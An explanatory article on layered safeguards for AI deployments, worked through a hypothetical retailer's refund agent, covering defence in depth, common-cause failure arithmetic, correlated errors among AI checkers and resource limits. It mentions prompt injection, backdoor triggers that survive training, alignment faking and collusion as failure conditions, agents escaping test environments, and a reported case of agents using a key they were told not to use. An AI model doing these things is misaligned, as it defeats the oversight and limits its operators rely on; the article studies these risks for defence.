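# Layered risk mitigation in an AI deployment: how technical, organisational, legal and trust measures work together

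## AI deployments and the measures that reduce their risks

Layered risk mitigation means using several different kinds of safeguards around one artificial intelligence (AI) system, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. A typical set might include a spending cap in a payment service, a manager with the right to switch the system off, a legal duty to report accidents, and a plain notice to customers about what the system tends to get wrong. The approach is much older than AI, and nuclear engineers, airlines and hospitals have all used it. It matters more for AI now that many systems send emails, run code and buy things as well as answer questions, because a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

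### The parts of a deployment

A *deployment* is an AI system in use, together with its tools, data, users and the organisation that runs it. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or making payments, rather than only producing text. Much of the damage an agent can do depends on what people have connected it to, so the whole deployment needs protection, not only the model.

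In a hypothetical but ordinary deployment, an online retailer puts an agent in its customer-service chat to handle refund requests. The agent runs on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, that the retailer rents from an AI company. The retailer's staff write the agent's instructions, which cover the returns policy, acceptable proofs of purchase and when to hand over to a person. The agent has three tools, which let it look up an order, read the customer's record and send money through a payment service. It gets access to each tool with credentials, the digital keys that identify it and determine what it may do. Monitoring consists of a log of every conversation and payment, plus alerts to staff. The users are the customers, a few of whom are dishonest, and the clerks who take over hard cases. The organisation is the retailer, which sets the refund policy, pays for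 mistakes and employs the people who can switch the agent off.

The retailer lets the agent issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, at a maximum of 30 a minute. A clerk must approve any larger refund. Each running copy of the agent may pay out at most $10,000 a day, a limit it would reach in three minutes and twenty seconds if it issued $100 refunds at the maximum rate.

Several parties can change how this deployment behaves. The AI company is the *provider*, which builds or supplies the AI system, and the retailer is the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. The law defines both terms in its own way and attaches duties to them. The provider can retrain the model or close the retailer's account. The retailer cannot retrain the model, but it controls the instructions, tools, credentials and limits, and it knows the normal daily pattern of refunds. Customers can complain and appeal.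 A regulator can demand records, impose a fine or order the retailer to stop, usually long after the refund in question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds independent evaluators to the list. It also describes information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers as fragmented, which makes it harder to work out who is best placed to reduce a given risk.

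### Risk, mitigation and the timing of a measure

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) takes its definitions of risk and mitigation from the Society for Risk Analysis. A *risk* is the possibility that developing, deploying or using AI will have an unfortunate consequence. A *mitigation* is "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk", so it need not reduce both. The refund agent's daily cap only limits how much a fraud can cost, while an identity check only makes fraud less likely.

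Fraud is the obvious harm in this deployment. A customer might falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, or use prompt injection, which means typing a message that the model mistakes for an instruction from the retailer. The agent can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it, such as reading $8.90 as $89 or refunding the same order twice. It can leak data by giving one customer another's address or purchase history. And it can treat customers unfairly, for instance by rejecting valid claims more often when they are written in broken English.

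The retailer's limits address only harmful payments. Neither the cap nor the clerk's approval guards against a leaked address, which never passes through the payment service, or a wrongful refusal, which saves the retailer money.

Measures also differ in when they work. Some prevent the harmful event, some detect it, and some repair the damage. Safety engineers often draw this as a bow tie, with the event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and mark where controls could go on either side. For the refund agent, a credential that does not allow payments above $100 is a preventive measure, and an alert about five refunds to one customer in a week is a detective one. Reversing a payment, apologising to a customer and compensating them repair the damage.

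How much to rely on each of these depends on the harm. A retailer may reasonably accept a few mistaken $12 refunds and correct them the next morning, but it needs to prevent address leaks because it cannot undo them. Detection also has to be fast enough to limit the harm. An accountant who reads the log every evening will find the emptied allowance hours after those three minutes are over.

### Four kinds of measure

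Technical measures work through software or hardware. They include *resource limits*, which cap the resources a system can consume or commit, and *safety constraints*, which are conditions its behaviour must never violate, whatever its task. *Autonomy restrictions*, the rules on which decisions the system may make without a person's approval, are partly technical because software has to hold each restricted decision until a person responds. Organisational measures work through people and procedures. They are mainly *governance policies*, an organisation's binding rules on who makes decisions about an AI system, who checks it, who stops it and who is accountable for it. Legal measures are statutes, contracts and liability, which change what an organisation must do and what it pays if it does not.

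Trust measures are the least familiar. They tell people what a system can and cannot do, with the aim of *calibrated trust*, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is at the task. Public debate usually treats trust as something to increase. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it, and that recent incidents, including agents breaking out of test environments and bypassing safeguards, had damaged that trust. Too little trust is a fair worry, but too much is also a risk. A clerk who trusts the refund agent too much will approve its $400 proposals without reading them, so the approval step will no longer protect anyone.

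The four kinds of measure overlap in this same step. Software holds the payment, a company rule specifies which clerk may release it, a statute may require a person to be involved, and the clerk needs an accurate idea of how often the agent is wrong.

### What organisations recommend

In December 2025, Saeri and colleagues, most of whom belong to the research group MIT FutureTech, published a rapid scan of measures that reduce AI risks. It covered 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, standards, academic reports, a scorecard of AI companies and a California bill. The researchers extracted 831 mitigations by hand, after finding that language models invented, merged or left out items. Over three rounds of revision, they grouped 815 of these mitigations into four categories and 23 subcategories.

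| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Governance and operational process, both mainly organisational in the sense above, together make up nearly two thirds of the total. Law has no category of its own, so the scan lists measures from the bill and a draft European code of practice under the other headings.

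The shares do not measure importance, because a category grows when the writers of a long document split one activity into many recommendations. Two documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, supplied 373 of the 831 items, or 45%. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or how widely organisations have adopted it.

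The scan also cannot show whether any mitigation works, because it collected recommendations from documents, not the results of following them. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or interaction effects, yet someone combining measures needs to know how they interact. Their taxonomy lists defence in depth as one example under model safety engineering, alongside input filters and robustness training, although it is a way of arranging the other entries. The web version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, presents the taxonomy as a draft, to be revised after a systematic review.

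Most of the 13 documents also address companies that build the most capable models, and are less useful to a retailer that rents one. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents, and that report's ten principles fit the refund case better. The first is least privilege, the old security rule that a system should have no more access than its task needs. Others include traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. For the retailer, least privilege would mean giving the agent a credential that lets it read the order in question but not the whole customer database.

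Organisations' responses to AI failures look rather different from what the frameworks recommend. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the responses described in one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three public collections of AI incidents. They tried to fit these responses into the MIT categories but had to add four more: restricting or withdrawing the system; legal and regulatory enforcement; financial remedies and market restrictions; and denial. These four and two smaller additions to the old categories account for 37% to 42% of all labels, depending on the collection.

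Some of that gap comes from the source material, since news articles cover lawsuits but not engineers' quiet fixes. The gap still suggests that the frameworks give repair too little weight. Denial is hardly a mitigation, and Popchanovska and colleagues argue that it can prolong the harm by delaying the feedback that courts, regulators and the public need. Because their study records responses as news articles described them, it does not establish that anyone carried them out that way. Like the MIT scan, it also cannot show whether any of them helped.

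### Defence in depth

*Defence in depth* means using several layers so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. A *layer* is one mitigation in a set meant to stop the same harm. The nuclear industry took the phrase from the military. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to mean multiple independent and redundant layers of protection, on the assumption that both people and machines will sometimes fail. For example, its 1980 fire rules require operators to prevent fires, to detect and put out those that start anyway, and, in case both of these fail, to make sure that a fire still burning cannot keep the reactor from shutting down safely.

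Regulators can also weaken a layer of protection by allowing exceptions. The rules required insulation that would protect certain power cables from fire for an hour, but the commission allowed the Indian Point plant in New York to use insulation that lasted 24 minutes.

The best-known model of layered defences comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who developed it around 1990. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes are active failures, such as a clerk approving the wrong refund. Others are latent failures, such as a badly designed approval screen, which can go unnoticed for months before it contributes to an accident. The model shifted attention away from blaming the last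 person involved, and it spread through aviation and medicine.

Critics of the Swiss cheese model think people apply it too widely. One problem is that it makes every accident look like a series of failures. Popchanovska and colleagues cite a different account by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, in which ordinary variations in several steps combine to cause an accident even though no single component fails. For example, one person could open ten accounts and claim $95 on each from the refund agent. Every payment would be under $100, the rate would be normal, the daily total would be far below the cap, and no clerk would see a request. Each of the retailer's limits would work as designed, but the claims would pass through a *gap between layers* that strengthening any one layer would not close.

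The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports that AI developers were adopting defence in depth to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures. They had reason to, because by their own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers given ten attempts at a prompt injection still succeeded about half the time. The update's version of the cheese diagram has four slices: training that discourages harmful behaviour, filters and other controls on the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb whatever gets through.

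In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a combination of technical, organisational and societal measures, and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together, since none is fully effective alone. They note that several companies refer to defence in depth in their published safety frameworks. They define defence in depth as having independent layers. How much a second layer adds depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. They also acknowledge that evidence on how well risk management works in the real world remains limited, in part because so few incidents are reported.

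The layers may also not always be in place. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have repeatedly failed to deploy safeguards on the models they run internally. A retailer rents different models, but it cannot easily check those either, because there are still few outside assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks.

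## What a second safeguard adds to the first

A second safeguard around the refund agent costs money, delays some honest customers and needs staff to maintain it. The case for adding one anyway rests on three premises:

1. No single measure is reliable enough.
2. Different measures fail under different conditions, so one can stop what another lets through.
3. Adding a measure does not weaken the others, as it would if clerks read refund proposals less carefully once they knew that a filter had screened them.

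All three conditions have to hold. Even when there are good reasons to want a backup, two smoke alarms on the same dead circuit protect a house no better than one.

### How reliable one measure needs to be

A safeguard's *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how often people try and how much harm one success does. Suppose a filter misses 1% of prompt injections. If customers make 200 attempts and each has that same chance of success, the probability that at least one gets through is about 87%. A retailer can accept that risk if a successful attempt yields a $90 refund, but not if it reveals another customer's address.

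The published figures for language models are much worse than 1%. In one case, prompt injections succeeded about half the time within ten attempts. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. Three standard training methods, applied together, failed to remove the trigger. They also point out that every safeguard depends on people who write code and hardware that runs it, and both can fail.

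A second safeguard adds less when the first is a mechanical rule. A payment service that rejects every payment above $100 has nothing to interpret. Barring a bug or a wrong setting, it will reject the thousandth attempt as surely as the first, so a second measure against oversized payments would add little. Backup matters more for filters, models and clerks, which have to judge what a message means or whether a claim is true.

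### The arithmetic of independent layers

Two layers are *independent* if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Their miss rates then multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P is the share of dangerous actions that gets past all n layers. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of frauds together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The single technique leaves a 1% risk. The ten leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail on the same occasions, the risk stays at 10%, and the single technique is safer.

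Most real pairs of safeguards lie between these extremes. In general, the chance that both layers fail equals the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. Rausand sets out this rule for industrial equipment in *Common Cause Failures*. When someone is choosing a second safeguard, that conditional chance matters more than the second safeguard's overall miss rate.

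Suppose the retailer's existing check misses 10% of frauds. A new fraud model misses only 5% overall, but it uses the same customer messages, so it misses 40% of the frauds that the existing check misses. Together they let through 4% of all frauds. A cruder check against the courier's delivery records misses 20% of all frauds, and also 20% of those that the existing check misses. Combined with the existing check, it lets through only 2%, so it is the better addition even though it misses more frauds on its own. Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to research funding, and would often favour a technique that fails in different conditions over one that fails less often.

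Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if each layer can block an action by itself. Some organisations instead require several checks to agree before blocking anything, usually because they worry about the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that a safeguard blocks. Requiring agreement lowers this rate but lets more harmful actions through. The table assumes three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims.

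| Rule for blocking a refund | Frauds missed | Honest claims blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single check | 10% | 5% |
| Any of the three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of the three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27.1% | 0.01% |

When any one of the three checks can block a claim, their miss rates multiply together, so fewer frauds get through, but their false alarm rates roughly add up. On a day with 980 honest claims, the retailer would hold up about 140 of them, compared with 49 under a single check. When all three checks must flag a claim to block it, false alarms almost disappear, but more than a quarter of frauds get through, compared with 10% under a single check. Two-out-of-three voting, a common arrangement in industrial safety systems, produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single check. If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, the results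 for all three combinations move towards the single check's 10% miss rate and 5% false alarm rate.

### Failures with a common cause

A *common-mode failure* occurs when several layers fail from one shared cause. Zio (2025) shows in a lecture how one such cause can dominate the total risk. Suppose each component in a system fails with probability 0.2, and the system works as long as one of them does. Multiplying these probabilities puts the chance that 15 components all fail below a target of one in ten billion. But they all run on one power supply, which fails with a probability of one in 100,000. The true risk is therefore at least 100,000 times the target, and adding a sixteenth component would not fix this.

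Engineers often estimate this effect with the *beta-factor model*. They split each layer's failures into two parts. A share b has a common cause that disables every layer at once, and the rest are independent. If n layers each have a miss rate of p, the share that gets past all of them is approximately:

P = b·p + ((1 − b)·p)ⁿ

The term b·p is the chance of the common failure, and it does not contain n. Adding layers shrinks only the other term, so b·p is a floor under the whole system. With p at 10%, the formula gives these results:

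| Layers | Independent (b = 0) | b = 1% | b = 10% | b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, three layers let through about 1.07%, more than ten times what the product rule predicts. A fourth layer brings this down only to 1.01%, while halving the share of failures with a common cause would bring it to 0.59% with three layers. The second layer is still worth adding, since it cuts misses from 10% to 1.81%. After that, the retailer gains more from finding out what its layers have in common.

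Rausand separates the *root cause* of a failure from the *coupling factor*, the property that exposes several items to the same cause. He says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. In one of his examples, two pressure sensors share one pipe connection, so a plug of solids stops both from measuring the pressure. At the retailer, the agent and a fraud filter might both look up the order in one database. If the database wrongly lists a parcel as lost, both will approve the refund, however different their software is.

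The right value of b is hard to know. According to Rausand, the international standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions that yields a value between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the parts that act, such as valves. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and found higher values. Their estimates ranged from 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For gas detectors, the figure rose from 7% to 15%. The rates also varied greatly between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

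A value measured on valves gives no information about prompt filters, so the table illustrates the problem but cannot predict a miss rate for the refund agent. The model is also crude because, as Rausand notes, it assumes that a common cause disables every layer, whereas a real one might disable two out of four.

Layers can also fail together when they share no parts and all are working as intended, because some cases are hard for every layer. Suppose 90% of fraudulent claims are clumsy and 10% are skilful. Each of two checks misses 5% of the clumsy claims and 55% of the skilful ones, or 10% overall. Even if the checks fail independently on any particular claim, both will miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, of fraudulent claims. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give 1%.

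Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes this in a general form that goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s:

P = (average miss rate of A) × (average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance, which is 2.25 percentage points in the example, measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. In discussing software that AI models write, defend and test, Ghanem argues that models with a common origin add to the covariance because they tend to treat the same things as normal. A model that tends to write a certain flaw will also tend to fail to flag it.

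Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which claims to submit. If a fraudster has learned to write skilful claims, the two checks together miss 30% of them, regardless of the average miss rate across all customers.

### Training methods that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects the methods that AI developers use, or might use, to make models safe. They took seven alignment techniques, meaning methods meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, and seven general conditions under which such a technique might fail:

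- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, in money or in performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake agreement with their developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
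- Models carry over the wrong lesson from safety training to new situations.

They then judged, technique by technique, which conditions would be a problem.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
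| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1 | 2 |
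| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

The top three techniques are inexpensive and fit the way companies already train models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback is vulnerable to all of them except collusion. A developer who combines all three is therefore still exposed to the other five.

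Other combinations look better. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear weakness, the risk that a model learns the wrong lesson from its safety training. That weakness affects every technique except Scientist AI, which developers may avoid because it would probably yield less capable systems. Dung and Mai also caution that some techniques may not work together at all. As far as they know, nobody has yet built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

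Dung and Mai are reasoning about how the techniques would behave, and they call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. Their table marks each entry yes, no or unclear and gives no probabilities, so two techniques can share a failure condition and still rarely fail together. Some entries are also disputable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, testing and organisational controls, which are the measures a retailer can actually add to the refund agent. Dung and Mai consider these promising as further layers because they differ in important ways from the seven techniques.

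### Programs written separately

Software engineers ran experiments on independent failure before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. The method gives its full benefit only if the programs fail independently.

In the classic test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

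Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from different universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers have limited precision.

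Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, leading different people to make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, whose ambiguities had already been removed through an earlier experiment. They also said that N-version programming might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

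Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students, using the same specification, 200 entry tests and million trials. Five coding tools running 23 different models each wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
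|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' models.

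Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs will outvote it. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 tests.

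In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a broader set of tasks, made up of 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. A single remaining solution was fully correct 88% of the time on average. A majority vote of three raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently.

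When all the solutions came from one model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%, so more copies of the same model added very little. The overlap was also greatest on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most needed. No combination of models did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair reached 97%, while one of its members reached 98% by itself. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the best single model before paying for several. They did not test the largest models available, so their exact percentages may not carry over to newer systems.

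What a system does when its programs disagree also matters. Majority voting has to produce an answer every time, but Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that could stop instead. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. In such a design, an error in one program causes harm only if the other makes the same error. The refund agent can work this way too, since a payment can wait for a clerk when two checks disagree. The retailer then loses money only when both checks fail on the same payment, but in the experiments such coincident failures were more common than chance would predict.

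### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many AI safeguards are language models that check whether another model's output is safe, accurate or within policy. They are useful to the extent that they do not make the same errors as the model they check.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the overlap on multiple-choice questions by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Including correct answers would have inflated the overlap, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Models' errors were correlated, and more so when the models came from one developer, shared a base architecture or were more accurate. Replacing a weak judge with a better model should therefore reduce its mistakes, but the remaining ones may be closer to those of the system it checks. Part of the overlap may be harmless,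 because some wrong answers are nearly right and would attract any competent reader. Ghanem cites further studies with similar results, including one in which models used as evaluators recognised and favoured their own writing.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well general language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. A second decision model, from another vendor and built on a different base, had correlated errors on six of the seven sets of graded scores. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

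Possible reasons for this include similar training, a very literal reading of the criteria, and a tendency to avoid top marks, but the study's data could not separate them. The human raters may also have disagreed among themselves on some of the apparent errors, in which case the judges were not clearly wrong. The study included only two decision models, so the result may not hold for others.

### How far diversity helps

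The layers may have been too similar. An organisation could vary their suppliers, their methods and the information they use, but the evidence that each change helps is uneven.

Changing supplier helps a little. In the contest problems, mixing models raised a three-way vote's share of the possible gain from 27% to 44%, while changing the style of prompt made hardly any difference. The best-matched pair of models reached 59%, so it matters which models are combined. But Ron and colleagues found that, of 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools in which both programs sometimes failed, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ghanem explains that a second vendor adds less protection than it seems to because companies train their models on much the same public data. Two products can therefore have separate owners and staff and still have the same blind spots. A retailer that buys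 its agent from one company and its fraud filter from another may even be running both on the same rented model.

Using different methods can, in principle, reduce shared failures further. Ghanem cites a theoretical result by Littlewood and Miller that programs made by deliberately different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because one method is strong where the other is weak. Neither of the 2026 coding experiments really tested this, since language models wrote all the programs from the same written task. The clearest cases involve safeguards that do not interpret language. For example, a payment service can enforce a $100 limit however a customer words a message. Similarly, Ghanem says that software-analysis tools that follow fixed rules and mathematical proofs restore independence for the types of fault they cover. These safeguards do not prevent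 other faults or correct mistakes in the rules themselves. If the returns policy wrongly lists a product as refundable, the agent, the filter and the clerk will all follow the policy correctly and approve the claim.

The case for giving the second safeguard different information from the first rests mostly on reasoning so far, though the reasoning is strong. The courier's delivery scan can expose a false claim about a missing parcel however well the customer writes, because the customer does not control the scan. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary has no such independent evidence. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The retailer could therefore show its clerks the order and the evidence first and the agent's recommendation afterwards, which would take some extra time but no new software.

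An organisation can also measure how independent its layers are. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which two layers fail together by the rate expected if they were independent. A ratio of 1 means the layers fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. His central claim is that models with a common origin will fail together when they build, defend and test the same software, but he acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis.

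For the refund agent, staff could stage 500 fraudulent claims. Suppose each of two checks missed 50 of them. If the checks failed independently, about five claims would get past both. If 25 did, the ratio of actual to expected joint misses would be five, and the retailer would know that the second check was halving its losses, not cutting them by nine tenths as expected under the product rule. Staff can stage only the frauds they think of, and real fraudsters adapt, so the test would need repeating.

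Tests of this kind work for miss rates of a few per cent, but they cannot support claims of extreme safety, as Butler and Finelli argued at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To be 95% confident that two layers fail together less than once in a million attacks, a tester would need about three million attacks without a joint failure. At 1,000 attacks a day, that would take more than eight years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

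## Resource limits

Resource limits cap what an AI system can consume or commit. The refund agent already has three, which cap the size, rate and daily total of its refunds. These limits apply whether or not a claim is honest, so they restrict good and bad refunds alike.

### What a limit can cap

Providers usually bill by the *token*, a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task. In the table, the $10,000 and 30-a-minute limits are the retailer's own, and the other figures are illustrative.

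| Resource | Possible limit for the refund agent | What it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $10,000 in refunds a day for each copy | Losses from fraud and repeated mistakes |
| Tokens and computing time | 50,000 tokens per conversation | The retailer's bill for the model |
| Run time | 10 minutes of work per claim | Loops in which the agent never finishes |
| Rate and number of actions | 30 refunds a minute, 3 per conversation | How fast losses grow |
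| Sub-agents | 2 at a time | Multiplication of the other limits |
| Storage and network use | 1 megabyte of outgoing data per conversation | The size of a data leak |

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it uses to reason, from its external budget, the resources its actions commit, such as money, time or warehouse space. A cap on one does little to limit the other. An agent needs very little text to issue a $100 refund, so a tight token cap would barely slow fraudulent refunds.

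A limit also differs from a permission in that it controls how much a system may do, rather than which kinds of action it may take. The agent's credential lets it send refunds but not change prices, a restriction that no spending cap could impose. Mistakes in permissions can still make a bill larger. InfoQ (2026) reported on a team that built a chatbot to run on Haiku, a small and cheap model, and expected to pay under $100. The access keys worked for every model on Amazon's Bedrock service, which made the eventual damage worse.

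### From metering to a stopped task

To enforce a limit, software has to measure use, warn someone as the limit approaches, block whatever would exceed it, and leave the unfinished task in a safe state.

Refunds are easy to measure because the amount is known before the money is sent. The payment service can first subtract a $90 refund from the day's allowance, and refuse it if too little remains. Token use is harder to measure in advance because nobody knows how long a model's answer will be until it ends. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) describes test runs with a one-cent ceiling that stopped only after estimated spending had reached 48 cents in one case and 40 in another. Bartak's protocol had described the ceiling as a reservation, but the software stopped each run after it had exceeded the ceiling.

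A true reservation sets money aside before each call to the model. The system in *MeterRouter* (2026) first reserves the minimum cost of the remaining steps, then converts the rest of the budget into a hard cap on the length of the next answer. The tool in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reserves a cautious estimate and refuses any call that would break the cap. In 160 live tests, it never overspent or wrongly refused a call. However, its default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each could have $3,000 a day tied up in a prepaid account. Counting tokens almost exactly instead adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

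Spending alerts are useful only if someone reads them in time. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), OpenAI's alerts notify a team but do not stop requests. A customer who wants requests to fail at the limit has to turn on a separate setting. Anthropic returns an error once usage reaches its limits. Cloud billing data can also be late. InfoQ puts the lag in billing alerts at roughly a day, and Kelly, writing for a vendor of agent controls, points out that Amazon's budgeting tool updates at most three times a day, while an agent loop can run in seconds.

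The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, therefore wants hard caps to be the default. He acknowledges that businesses do not want their applications to fail when a budget runs out, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. Google Cloud introduced spending caps in July 2026, and Amazon began offering them to a limited number of customers in September. The retailer can easily accept a hard cap, since some customers would simply wait for a clerk if the agent stopped. A hospital would need to think harder before setting a cap that could shut off a system its nurses rely on.

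Stopping an agent at a bad moment can itself do damage. If the refund agent runs out of tokens after sending a payment but before recording it, the next copy to pick up the claim may pay again. Giving each refund a unique reference number solves this, because the payment service can then reject a repeat. Another approach is to stop early. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* documents a program that coordinates coding agents and, by default, gives an agent one last turn to save its work and write a summary when 20% of the budget remains.

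### Why the limit has to sit outside the agent

The retailer could write "never refund more than $10,000 a day" in the agent's instructions, but this would not stop the agent from exceeding that limit. At the software company Improvado, agents spent $1,768 in one night using a key they had been instructed not to use. They had met an obstacle, found the working key in their local environment and carried on. No attacker was involved, and the agents' actions did not trigger an alert.

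Providers now offer budgets that a model can see, but these serve a different purpose. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running token countdown that helps Claude pace its work and finish tidily. The countdown is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and Claude may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic does enforce a separate parameter that cuts off each response at a set length. This limit applies to single requests, so someone else still has to track the total for a task that takes 50 requests.

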